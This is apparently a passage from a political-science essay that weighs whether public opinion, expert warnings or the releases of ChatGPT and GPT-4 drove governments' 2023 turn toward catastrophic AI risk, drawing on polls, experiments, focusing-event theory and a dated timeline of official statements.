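The claim that the public followed requires that warnings change what people think. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, with short summaries, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

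The existential headlines slightly raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rise was 0.28 points in February 2024 and 0.25 in June, equivalent to about one person in four moving up one point. In June the researchers also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rise of 0.31 was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing many hypotheses. People in all the groups still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than a catastrophe.

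It is hard to say how well this result applies to 2023. By 2024 many people in the control group must already have heard that AI might end humanity, so the headlines may have had less effect than the first warnings did. But the researchers had participants read headlines they might otherwise have skipped. The experiment also tested the effect of news coverage in general, not of statements by a particular scientist.

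Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that existential warnings distract people from immediate harms. This bears on a complaint by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, that existential fears became the main focus in 2023 and often overshadowed those harms. But the complaint was mainly about policy, and Congress may have less attention to spare than survey respondents.

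A smaller study, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, appears to show larger effects. It ran ten surveys of 50 people each, and the share who raised their estimate of the risk ranged from 26 to 64 percent, depending on which media item they saw. The study counted every increase as a success and treated decreases the same as no change. People seldom give the same percentage twice, so some of those increases would probably have happened even if people had seen nothing about AI risk.

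*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in the talk that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Kestin, a Harvard physicist, offered counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered surveys both before and after it. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, if companies develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Nine of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

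The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on human extinction, and they arrived far more worried than most AI researchers. There was no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Still, the difference between newcomers and experts is roughly what Zaller's model implies. Everyone in the room received the message, so those who follow the subject were no more likely to receive it than newcomers, and a new argument has more influence on someone who has few others in mind.

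Changing people's minds is also easier than getting them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them. They argue that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. The extinction warnings of 2023 could therefore have raised concern without making AI an issue people would vote on.

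### Divided experts and distrustful Britons

People who hear experts argue both sides may not change their minds at all, and AI experts did disagree. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to Kestin and Soares. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very large figures. The survey itself was controversial. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only about 14 percent of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond.

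*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Its author attributes their lack of concern partly to this, but people who already fear AI may be more likely to study its safety. Either way, the public could only respond to what it heard, and the warnings probably reached more people than the objections did. The extinction statement was a single sentence signed by famous people, while the objections were scattered and harder to summarise.

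Distrust should also weaken a cue. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* (2023), published in the week of the Bletchley summit, found that 18 percent of Britons thought technology companies would develop AI responsibly. Only 14 percent were confident that British governments could regulate it effectively, and Conservative voters were hardly more confident than Labour ones. But someone who doubts that ministers can control AI might still believe them when they call it dangerous, and a company head who warns about his own product may be more convincing because he seems to be speaking against his interests. The article gives no figures for trust in scientists such as Hinton, who had the best claim to be believed.

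A more serious problem is that British opinion barely moved. In the week of the summit, 18 percent said their first thought about AI was the risk to humanity's survival, while 50 percent thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. YouGov had found essentially the same in May, and answers to the survey's other questions had not changed. Between the two polls, Sunak had announced the summit and given a speech on AI's dangers. If Britons had been taking their view from him, the share who thought first of survival should have risen. However, the May poll came after the pause letter, so it cannot show whether the letter had already alarmed people.

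### What should have happened if experts led

If experts led officials, officials should have changed their position soon after hearing from them, without waiting for polls to show more worry. They should have cited scientists and company heads more than constituents when explaining their decisions, and their policies should have resembled what the experts proposed. Sunak's AI Safety Institute, which he set up to test new AI models, fits that last prediction better than the general slowdown that most American voters wanted in AIPI's poll would have.

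If the public followed experts and officials, concern should have risen after news of the pause letter, after the extinction statement, or after officials' warnings. Worry about extinction should have grown more than worry about jobs, particularly among people who follow the news. If polls that repeated the same question show no rise, the public was not following, though experts could still have led officials. Concern that people took from experts and officials should also have weakened once the news stopped covering the warnings, and it should have split along party lines once party leaders began to disagree about AI.

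## The case that the same events moved both

If ChatGPT alarmed voters and officials at about the same time, it makes little sense to ask which group led. Political scientists have studied such shared shocks for decades, mostly after disasters.

### Policy windows and focusing events

The best-known theory comes from a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, summarise it as three streams. The problem stream contains the problems competing for officials' attention, and the policy stream contains proposed solutions. The politics stream consists of the parties in power, interest groups and the national mood, which is what elected officials think the public wants. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens, and people promoting a proposal get a chance to put it on the government's agenda. The Washington advisers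 who had proposals ready before officials wanted them would belong to the policy stream.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for something that draws attention to a problem that had gone unnoticed. He included disasters, symbols that suddenly catch on and politicians' personal experiences. In 1997 Thomas Birkland narrowed the term to sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, mainly to one area or community, and that policymakers and the public learn of "virtually simultaneously". When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, senators and voters saw the same pictures of oil-covered wildlife. The next year Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act. The spill explains why both senators and voters were upset, whether or not either group influenced the other.

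### Whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 fit the definition

ChatGPT's release was sudden, and policymakers and the public could discover it in the same week. But it had no obvious victims, and the dangers it suggested were not confined to one place. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, adds that the main players do not control focusing events. OpenAI, however, chose when to release ChatGPT. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the launch as a media event, which organisers stage carefully to attract attention. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's modest description of ChatGPT as a research preview.

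Kingdon's looser definition fits better. One of his examples, which Birkland recounts, is the CAT scanner, a hospital machine. It became a symbol of rising medical costs because people already vaguely sensed that costs were a problem. ChatGPT may likewise have become a symbol of a vague unease about intelligent machines, and a minister who asked it to draft a speech would have had the kind of personal experience Kingdon meant. But if ChatGPT worked mainly as a symbol, the unease came first, and the account that puts the public ahead of government is partly right.

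The definition of a focusing event fits experts worst. DeLeo and colleagues deny that COVID-19 was a typical focusing event, partly because experts had expected a pandemic. Many AI researchers had likewise watched language models improve for years. A shared shock can therefore explain why voters and officials moved together, but experts who had warned about AI since the 2010s held their views before ChatGPT was released, and its release at most persuaded them that people would now listen.

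DeLeo and colleagues report that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, so one event is often not enough. GPT-4 matters to this account because its release in March gave anyone who had dismissed ChatGPT as a toy in December a reason to reconsider.

News coverage gives some idea of the size of the shock. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The monthly average rose a little over sixfold, from 132 articles to 842. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true increase could be smaller. The second six months, which ended on 31 May 2023, also included the pause letter, so ChatGPT did not produce all of the increase by itself.

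### Why whoever is measured first looks like the leader

Two hypothetical countries differ only in the dates of their polls and speeches. A company releases a startling AI system in both on 1 March. In each country, voters and ministers start to worry that day, and neither group pays any attention to the other.

| Date | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Voters and ministers start to worry | Voters and ministers start to worry |
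| 3 March | | A reporter asks a minister about AI, and she says she is worried |
| 10 March | A poll finds that worry is up 10 points | |
| 20 April | A minister gives a speech about her worries | |
| 15 May | | A poll finds that worry is up 10 points |
| Apparent leader | The public | The government |

More frequent measurement does not solve the problem. Let *S*(*t*) be the size of the shock in week *t*. Suppose the public reacts after one week and officials after three, because their speeches need approval:

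Public attention: *P*(*t*) = *p* × *S*(*t* − 1)

Official attention: *O*(*t*) = *q* × *S*(*t* − 3)

It follows that *O*(*t*) = (*q*/*p*) × *P*(*t* − 2). Public attention perfectly predicts officials' attention two weeks later, even though voters have no influence on officials in this example. A vector autoregression, the method Barberá and colleagues applied to Congress, would show the public leading unless it also included the shock.

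Some of the possible causes could hardly have reached certain people. If those people changed their minds too, those causes cannot be the whole explanation.

### Local officials with little AI policy to make

Local politicians in the United States are a reasonable test of this explanation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected county, municipal and township officials, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Both surveys used random samples and the same questions. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. The margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be chance. Support rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, but the difference between the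 two increases was not statistically significant.

Across the two surveys, 57 percent of these officials thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half did not feel informed enough to make them. Think tanks in Washington had little reason to brief local officials about advanced AI, and the officials were unlikely to lose their seats over it. Their views also shifted, which suggests that lobbying and electoral pressure were not the only causes.

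ChatGPT may not have been the cause. The second survey began after the pause letter, and the extinction statement came out while it was under way. Local officials follow the news, so they may have taken their cue from the scientists in it. Hatz and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out other influences. They also surveyed different people each year, so they cannot show that any individual changed their mind. Members of Congress may have reacted differently from local officials.

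The officials' expectations about AI changed less clearly than their support for regulation. The surveys asked about 17 possible effects between 2025 and 2050, including surveillance, jobs and war between great powers, but not extinction or loss of human control. Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in expectations about any of these effects, or in support for specific policies. The policy result is weak evidence of stability because each person saw only five of the 15 policy questions, which left about 170 answers per question each year. With samples that small, even a shift of 10 points could be due to chance.

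On a broader question about AI's overall effect up to 2100, the share of officials expecting a negative effect rose from 35 to 55 percent. This comparison may be less reliable, because the survey also used the question to measure the outcome of an experiment. Still, the officials seem to have become gloomier about AI in general without settling on a particular danger, roughly as one would expect if they were reacting to ChatGPT and not to a specific warning.

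### Four legislatures at once

A worldwide event should also have affected legislatures with very different voters. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Talk about AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. A shared event explains this more simply than four separate publics putting pressure on their politicians at the same time. ChatGPT's release is not the only candidate for that event, because the pause letter was also international news.

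The legislatures did not all focus on the same issues. American politicians emphasised defence, Singapore's talked about innovation and the workforce, and the European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance. Swiss politicians said comparatively little, and mostly about regulation. ChatGPT may have led politicians to talk more about AI without greatly changing what they said. A study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer supports this reading. It found that the European Parliament's narratives about AI remained largely the same from 2020 to 2024, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by CAIS, a German institute for internet research. Those narratives included confidence that governments could control AI, both before and after ChatGPT.

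### Why catastrophe and not cheating

The main weakness of this account is that ChatGPT's most obvious dangers were cheating, fraud, misinformation and lost jobs. It takes several more inferences to get from a chatbot that writes essays to human extinction, and many people who reacted to ChatGPT did not make them.

Ryazanov and colleagues read 400 sentences about AI that used language related to danger, half from before the launch and half from after it. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two-thirds. Much of the increase came from sentences about particular misuses, such as fraud and abuse. The share about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to about 30 percent, and some of the people who wrote those sentences may have had catastrophe in mind.

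The comparison is clearer in Sweden, because *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) separates near-term risks from long-term ones. It classifies 74 opinion pieces about AI from leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Near-term risks, such as biased facial recognition, were central to 31 pieces, while 11 dealt with hypothetical or existential risks and 32 made no central argument about risk. After ChatGPT's release, the number of pieces about near-term risks grew most, and the number about long-term risks grew more modestly.

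Politicians wrote 14 of the pieces, none of them about long-term risk. Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces on that subject, and academics and people from industry wrote two more together. None of the computer scientists wrote about it, and one mathematician wrote four pieces about it. The numbers are small, and opinion pieces don't show what a government is doing. But Swedes had the same chatbot as everyone else, and their politicians did not respond by writing about extinction. In Sweden, at least, that subject came mostly from a few academics.

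European Union policy discussions are another example. In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) studied policy documents and media articles from the period and found an emphasis on cybersecurity, education, unequal access to computing power, and the consequences of risks that occur at scale.

Earlier advances in AI had not alarmed American officials in this way either. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, examined 63 federal strategy documents on AI from 2016 to 2020. Nearly 96 percent of the focusing events they mentioned were traditional, such as technical advances, AI playing games, and military or geopolitical developments. The documents rarely mentioned warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Officials had noticed that AI was improving but had not concluded, at least on paper, that it might lead to catastrophe.

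A defender of the shared-shock account could reply that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were different in kind, and that a minister who saw both appear within four months could work out for himself that a much more powerful system might be dangerous. That is possible, but people interpret events with help from others. Birkland argues that a large event becomes a symbol to which participants in a policy debate attach whatever meaning suits their goals. Sunak may also have wanted to avoid duplicating the work of the G7, as his technology envoy said. The G7 published a code of conduct for AI companies in the week of the summit, according to ITPro Today. So even if ChatGPT got Sunak's attention, other people's work on AI may have influenced which danger he chose to emphasise.

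### Why it took months

The timing also fits this explanation poorly. About 25 weeks passed between ChatGPT's release and Sunak's meeting with the three company heads on 24 May. If using the chatbot was enough to alarm people, officials should have sounded alarmed by January or February.

Drafting takes time, so the mild British white paper of March may have reflected what officials thought in the autumn. But legislators in Brussels already had an AI bill, and they were slow as well. According to The Japan Times (2023), generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, was not prominent in their plans as late as February, and the original 108-page proposal mentioned "chatbot" only once. By mid-April they were rushing to update it.

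Something seems to have changed between February and April. GPT-4 came out on 14 March and the pause letter made news on 29 March, so a speech in April or May could be a response to either. This account has to treat the technology as the shock if it is to differ much from the one in which experts led. Some would count the letter as a focusing event too, since it was sudden and voters and officials heard about it together, but the letter was a warning from experts.

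Birkland looked for the effects of disasters over the following two years. Six months is quick by that standard, but with a two-year window almost anything that happened in 2023 would fit the account, which makes it harder to test.

### What to expect if the technology moved everyone

If the technology moved voters and officials together, public worry should have risen soon after ChatGPT's release and again after GPT-4's, including in polls taken before 29 March. Officials' private notes and early remarks should show the same pattern, even if their speeches came later. If either group became worried several months before the other, that would count against this explanation.

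If the same events moved both the public and governments, worry about AI should have grown even in countries where few experts were campaigning about extinction, especially among people who had used ChatGPT or heard a lot about it. Fears about jobs, cheating and misinformation should have risen at least as much as fear of extinction. Governments should have emphasised catastrophe only where somebody had already argued for doing so, as experts had in Britain.

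If the same events moved both the public and governments, interest should also have faded in quiet periods and returned when companies released new systems. The shock of seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4 would not fully explain public concern that kept climbing through months without a major release. Almost two years later, Tech Policy Press suggested that the policy window had been too small for what people trying to reduce the risks of advanced AI hoped to achieve, although Britain's new Labour government had mostly kept its predecessor's commitments.

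## Whether opinion moved before governments did

If the public led, its worry should have risen before officials changed their language. If it followed, worry should have risen after the warnings, and if the technology influenced everyone, worry should have risen soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Pollsters asked Americans many questions about AI in these years, but few of the answers can be compared. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list last updated in January 2024, contains 45 surveys with varying questions and methods. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* says that long-run, comparable data on the subject is rare. Only a few pollsters repeated a question at dates relevant to the 2023 turn.

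### The polls that repeated a question

Three polling series cover human extinction or something very close to it. Monmouth University (2023) asked Americans by telephone how worried they were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", a question it had first asked in 2015. YouGov (2023) reports how many people in Britain picked "robots/artificial intelligence" when shown a list of possible causes of human extinction and allowed to choose up to three. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reports how many Americans were concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

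| Series | Fieldwork | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, US: very or somewhat worried | 30 March–2 April 2015 | 1,005 | 44% |
| | 26–30 January 2023 | 805 | 55% |
| YouGov, Britain: AI among the likeliest causes of extinction | 11–12 September 2016 | 1,581 | 5% |
| | 21–23 January 2022 | 1,747 | 7% |
| | 31 May–1 June 2023 | 2,076 | 17% |
| YouGov, US: very or somewhat concerned | 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
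| | 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| | 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |

YouGov's own article dates the middle of the three British waves to February 2022, but the tables in YouGov's *Survey Results* (2022) give 21–23 January. The dates of the other two waves come from Clive Field, who catalogues British surveys that touch on religion and includes these because "a religious apocalypse" was one of the possible answers. His *Anticipated timing of human extinction and its likely causes* covers the 2016 wave. His *Likelihood of various human extinction events and the need for government contingency* gives the start of the 2023 wave as 31 May, the day after the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement.

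Pew asks a milder question, whether the increased use of AI "in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Someone who is sick of customer-service chatbots and has never thought about extinction could answer "more concerned". According to Pew Research Center (2026), 37 percent chose that answer on 1–7 November 2021, 38 percent on 12–18 December 2022 and 52 percent between 31 July and 6 August 2023. The 2021 survey described AI a little differently, as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do, so the 2022 and 2023 figures are more directly comparable. Those two figures come from Pew's probability-based panel, and 11,201 people answered in the summer of 2023.

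### Which changes are larger than chance

The margin of error on a difference between two polls is √(*m*₁² + *m*₂²), where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the margins of the separate polls. Monmouth University reports a margin of 3.1 points for its 2015 poll and 5.7 for its 2023 poll. The 2023 margin is larger mainly because it includes the extra uncertainty from weighting, which the 2015 margin leaves out. Without weighting, the 2023 sample of 805 people would have a margin of about 3.5 points, so weighting widened it by a factor of about 1.65. If weighting had the same effect in 2015, that poll's true margin was about 5.1 points, and the margin on the difference is √(5.1² + 5.7²), or about 7.6 points.

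The 11-point rise is therefore very probably real, though its true size could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points. Most of it was in the share of people who were "very worried", which rose from 16 to 25 percent. The "somewhat worried" share rose only from 28 to 30 percent.

The change in YouGov's American series is smaller and harder to classify. The simple formula gives a margin of error of 0.7 points for the very large April sample and 2.2 for the November one, so the margin on the difference is √(0.7² + 2.2²), or 2.3 points. The fall from 46 to 43 percent would therefore just count as real. But YouGov weights its opt-in samples, which can widen the margin. For a June 2025 poll of 1,112 people, YouGov (2025) gives a margin of roughly 4 points, while the formula gives 2.9. If weighting mattered as much in 2023, the margin on the difference is about 3 points and the fall could be chance.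 Either way, concern is unlikely to have risen by more than a point or two between April and November.

The first of these polls may have been flawed, because people who answered on 3 April had just read a question that mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After complaints on social media, YouGov asked again a few days later without that lead-in and again found 46 percent. The starting point therefore seems sound, at least for this kind of sample.

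In Britain, the figure rose from 5 to 7 percent between 2016 and 2022, but opinion may not have changed, because the margin of error on the rise is about 1.6 points before weighting and both percentages are rounded. The later rise from 7 to 17 percent has a margin of about 2 points, so it is far too large to be chance.

### Polls and official acts in date order

Two one-off polls also fall within this timeline. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* describes an Ipsos survey of 4,415 adults from 9 to 15 May, in which 61 percent thought AI posed risks to humanity, 22 percent disagreed and 17 percent were unsure. The Center for AI Safety cited the 61 percent figure when it released the extinction statement. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* reports on the AI Policy Institute's first poll,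 in July, in which 76 percent of 1,001 voters worried that machines would threaten humanity.

The American figures on AI's threat to humanity in 2023 were, in date order, 55, 46, 61, 76 and 43 percent, but only the 46 and 43 percent figures come from responses to the same question.

The United Nations and the European Union turned to catastrophic AI risk after Britain and the United States did. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, publicly took up the scientists' warning in June, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, did so in September.

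| Date in 2023 | Who | What they found, said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–30 January | Poll, US | Monmouth University: 55% worried about a threat to human existence |
| 14 March | Company | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 29 March | Experts | The pause letter makes news |
| 29 March | UK | White paper: "A pro-innovation approach" |
| 30 March | US | White House: "a comprehensive process in place", amid laughter about everyone dying |
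| 3 April | Poll, US | YouGov: 46% concerned about extinction |
| 7–11 April | Poll, US | YouGov: 46% |
| April | UK | Sunak's spokesman: "well aware" of the risks of artificial general intelligence |
| 9–15 May | Poll, US | Reuters/Ipsos: 61% see risks to humanity |
| 16 May | US | Senators question Sam Altman, who asks for regulation |
| 24 May | UK | UK Government: risks include "existential threats" |
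| 30 May | Experts | The Center for AI Safety releases the extinction statement |
| 31 May | US | John Kirby on extinction: "we're taking this extremely seriously" |
| 31 May–1 June | Poll, Britain | YouGov: 17% pick AI as a likely cause of extinction |
| 12 June | UN | Guterres urges governments to heed scientists who call AI an existential threat |
| 18–21 July | Poll, US | AI Policy Institute: 76% of voters worried about a threat to humanity |
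| 31 July–6 August | Poll, US | Pew Research Center: 52% more concerned than excited about AI in daily life |
| August | UK | The National Risk Register lists AI as a chronic risk |
| 13 September | EU | Von der Leyen repeats the extinction statement in her State of the Union speech |
| 26 October | UK | Sunak says that the dangers need addressing "head on" |
| 30 October | US | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
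| 1 November | 28 countries and the EU | The Bletchley Declaration warns of "catastrophic" harm |
| 20 November | Poll, US | YouGov: 43% concerned about extinction |

Britain's message on AI was still mixed in August. Gill and Shepley (2023), in *Government*, note that the National Risk Register treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a slow and continuing problem far short of extinction. Someone who read only the register could have missed the government's turn toward catastrophic risk.

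### Before the pause letter

At first sight, the dates suggest that public concern came first. In January 2023, Monmouth found that a majority were worried about AI ending humanity. That was two months before people in the White House press room laughed about the idea, and four months before Sunak discussed it with the AI companies. Nothing either government said later that year can have caused the worry Monmouth measured.

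Monmouth's two polls were almost eight years apart, so they don't show when worry rose. ChatGPT was available for only the last eight weeks of that period, and the worry could have grown in any of the years before its release.

Some public opinion probably moved before governments did. Hot Air's *Poll* (2019) reports an April 2019 survey by the pollster Scott Rasmussen, in which 57 percent of American voters called AI at least somewhat of a threat to the human race. A repost of the pollster's summary, *57% of voters believe that Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) is threat to the* (2019), adds that this was up three points from the previous November. These figures are not directly comparable with Monmouth's series, because the survey covered only voters and people may more easily call something a threat than say they are worried about it. Still, on this wording, a majority was uneasy about AI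 four years before the 2023 turn, when American officials were saying very little about catastrophe.

That weakens the claim that the public led, unless politicians began to take the worry seriously only once ChatGPT made it likely to matter at an election. This may be right, but then ChatGPT prompted the turn, and the polls only measure the worry that the public already had.

Monmouth's polling suggests that ChatGPT did not produce the whole rise in worry in eight weeks, although 60 percent of Americans had heard of such products by then. The share who had heard "a lot" about recent developments in AI grew from 12 to 35 percent, and it grew most among adults under 35, from 12 to 45 percent. Yet worry about human existence rose only from 42 to 46 percent in that age group, while it rose from 49 to 61 percent among people aged 55 and over. These subgroups are small and have wide margins of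 error. Across the whole sample, though, people who had heard a lot were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing, and that had also been true in 2015.

Answers to the poll's other questions hardly changed either. The share who thought that thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy was 72 percent in 2015 and 73 percent in 2023. The share who expected AI to do society more harm than good went from 42 to 41 percent. A shock from the technology in the winter of 2022–23 should have raised fears about jobs too. Those fears were already high, which left less room for a rise, but 27 percent of people could still have changed their minds.

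Pew's early figures also show little sign of an immediate shock. Its December 2022 survey began 12 days after ChatGPT's release, when many people had probably not tried the chatbot, and concern about AI in daily life was one point higher than 13 months before. General concern about AI was not visibly climbing through 2022, although a rise would be expected if growing public anxiety had been about to force the government to act.

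In Britain, support for government planning against AI threats also grew slowly before 2023. YouGov asked whether the government should be making contingency plans for each of several possible causes of extinction. In 2016, only 27 percent wanted plans for threats from robots and AI. By January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, 43 percent did, which YouGov notes was the biggest change for any threat on the list. The pandemic may explain part of the increase by making people keener on planning in general, since support for pandemic plans rose by 11 points over the same period. But support for planning against nuclear war rose by only three points, so a general interest in planning cannot explain the whole increase.

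This is the best evidence that some of the British public moved before ministers did. In early 2022, when the government's policy was to regulate AI lightly, more than four in ten Britons already thought ministers should be preparing for something worse. The finding is weaker evidence of public pressure, because wanting the government to have a contingency plan is a fairly small demand.

### From the winter to the summer of 2023

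American opinion moved sharply in 2023. Pew's 14-point rise happened sometime between 18 December 2022 and 31 July 2023. That period includes GPT-4, the pause letter, Altman's testimony, Sunak's meeting with the companies and the extinction statement, so the rise is consistent with almost any account of the turn.

Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) breaks down the results by how much people had heard about AI. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 to 47 percent among those who had heard a lot, and from 39 to 58 percent among those who had heard a little. The share of adults who had heard a lot also grew, from 26 to 33 percent.

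Greater familiarity with AI does not by itself explain the rise in concern. In December, people who had heard a lot about AI were less concerned than those who had heard a little, so growth in the first group alone would have lowered overall concern slightly, by about half a point. People who had heard about as much as before became more concerned, presumably because what they heard, or what the systems could do, had changed.

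The rise was slightly smaller among people who had heard a lot about AI (16 points) than among those who had heard less (19 points). This is weak evidence against the idea that the public got its worry from experts in the news, because some of the people who had heard a lot by August had heard less in December. Hearing a lot about AI is also not the same as hearing a lot about extinction.

The British rise is more clearly about catastrophe but harder to date. YouGov asked its question a second time in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and found every cause except nuclear war effectively unchanged since January. It then published nothing comparable until the wave of 31 May 2023. Over those 15 months, the share who picked AI rose by 10 points, while no other cause gained. Support for contingency plans also rose, to 64 percent.

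The British government had already changed its language when those interviews started, so the rise in worry was measured only after the official change. The rise itself may have begun earlier, in December or in March, when no pollster was asking Britons about the risk.

The extinction statement may have influenced the answers, since it was widely covered in the news when people responded. Headlines compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which were both options on the survey, and this could well have put AI in people's minds. Answers to this question can change quickly. Within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, the share who picked nuclear war had risen from 43 to 61 percent.

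Britons' first thoughts about AI suggest that the statement does not fully explain the rise. In May, 17 percent thought first of AI's apocalyptic potential, and that share had hardly changed by the Bletchley summit. The statement came out only at the end of May, so either its effect was brief or much of the rise had already happened. The pause letter, GPT-4 and the spread of ChatGPT could all help explain an earlier rise.

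British officials seem to have believed that the warnings came before public concern. Sunak responded to the extinction statement by saying "People will be concerned by the reports that AI poses an existential risk", and that he wanted them to be reassured. The UK Government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, from a regular official survey, found that many people recognised existential risks from AI, and suggested this was because that "narrative" had become more visible in the months before the interviews. Neither is a measurement of whether the warnings caused the concern, though what Sunak believed about the public is still relevant.

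No similar series of polls exists to compare with what EU and UN officials said. Guterres and von der Leyen both spoke after the extinction statement and echoed it, and von der Leyen repeated its only sentence. They therefore followed the experts, whether or not European or world opinion had already moved.

### American concern from April to November

YouGov's polls of Americans about extinction from AI cover the months when officials changed their positions most. The share who were concerned went from 46 percent on 3 April to 43 percent on 20 November.

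Americans' fear of extinction from AI did not rise through the summer and autumn of 2023, which counts against the claim that rising fear was driving American officials. It also counts against the claim that Americans were taking their view of the danger from the extinction statement, Sunak or their own government, since concern should then have grown after they spoke. Experts could still have persuaded officials directly.

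Differences between the parties also suggest that the public was not taking its cue from the Biden administration, since Democrats should then have been more worried than Republicans. In the Ipsos poll of May, 70 percent of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 agreed that AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60 percent of Joe Biden's voters. In the AI Policy Institute's July poll, the parties were almost level, with 78 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats worried.

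This argument has an important weakness, because the pause letter had already been in the news for five days when YouGov first asked. If the letter frightened people in those five days, the starting figure of 46 percent already included that fear, and the lack of change afterwards would mean only that later warnings added nothing. Americans could have followed the experts in the last days of March and then kept the same view.

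Monmouth's 55 percent in January, before the letter, and YouGov's 46 percent in April, after it, cannot be compared reliably enough to rule out a jump in concern. The questions were worded differently, and the polls also found opposite age patterns. In Monmouth's telephone poll, 61 percent of people aged 55 and over were worried, against 46 percent of those under 35. In YouGov's online poll, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned, against 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. The two methods probably reached different kinds of people, since it is hard to believe that the generations swapped places in ten weeks. Opt-in samples like YouGov's are also least reliable with the young. The error in comparing the polls could easily be larger than any effect the letter had.

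The same April poll gives some support to the view that the technology itself moved everyone. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63 percent were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Frequent users do not seem to have been more anxious in general, since the two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70 and 69 percent. Perhaps using the tools made people take the danger more seriously, or perhaps people who were already fascinated by AI both used it more and had read more about its risks. One poll cannot show which explanation is right. Monmouth had found no link in January between worry and how much people had heard.

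Two explanations could reconcile Pew's 14-point rise with YouGov's flat line. The rise may have mostly happened before April, while ChatGPT was spreading and GPT-4 was new, and both concern about AI in daily life and fear of extinction may have levelled off by the time officials began to act. Or people may have become more concerned about AI in their daily lives over the summer without becoming more afraid of extinction. The first explanation would support the accounts in which the public led or everyone reacted to the technology, while the second would make the rise largely irrelevant to catastrophic AI risk. Pew took no reading between December and the end of July, so its data can't show which is right.

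Later surveys slightly favor the view that the 2023 rise in concern was more lasting than a reaction to the news. Pew Research Center found 51 percent of respondents more concerned than excited about AI in August 2024, 50 percent in June 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026, so concern stayed near its higher 2023 level for three years. Worry caused by a few weeks of headlines should have faded once the headlines changed, although warnings about AI continued. Pew also notes that the rise among people aged 30 and over came mainly in the first two years after 2021, while concern among younger adults kept climbing.

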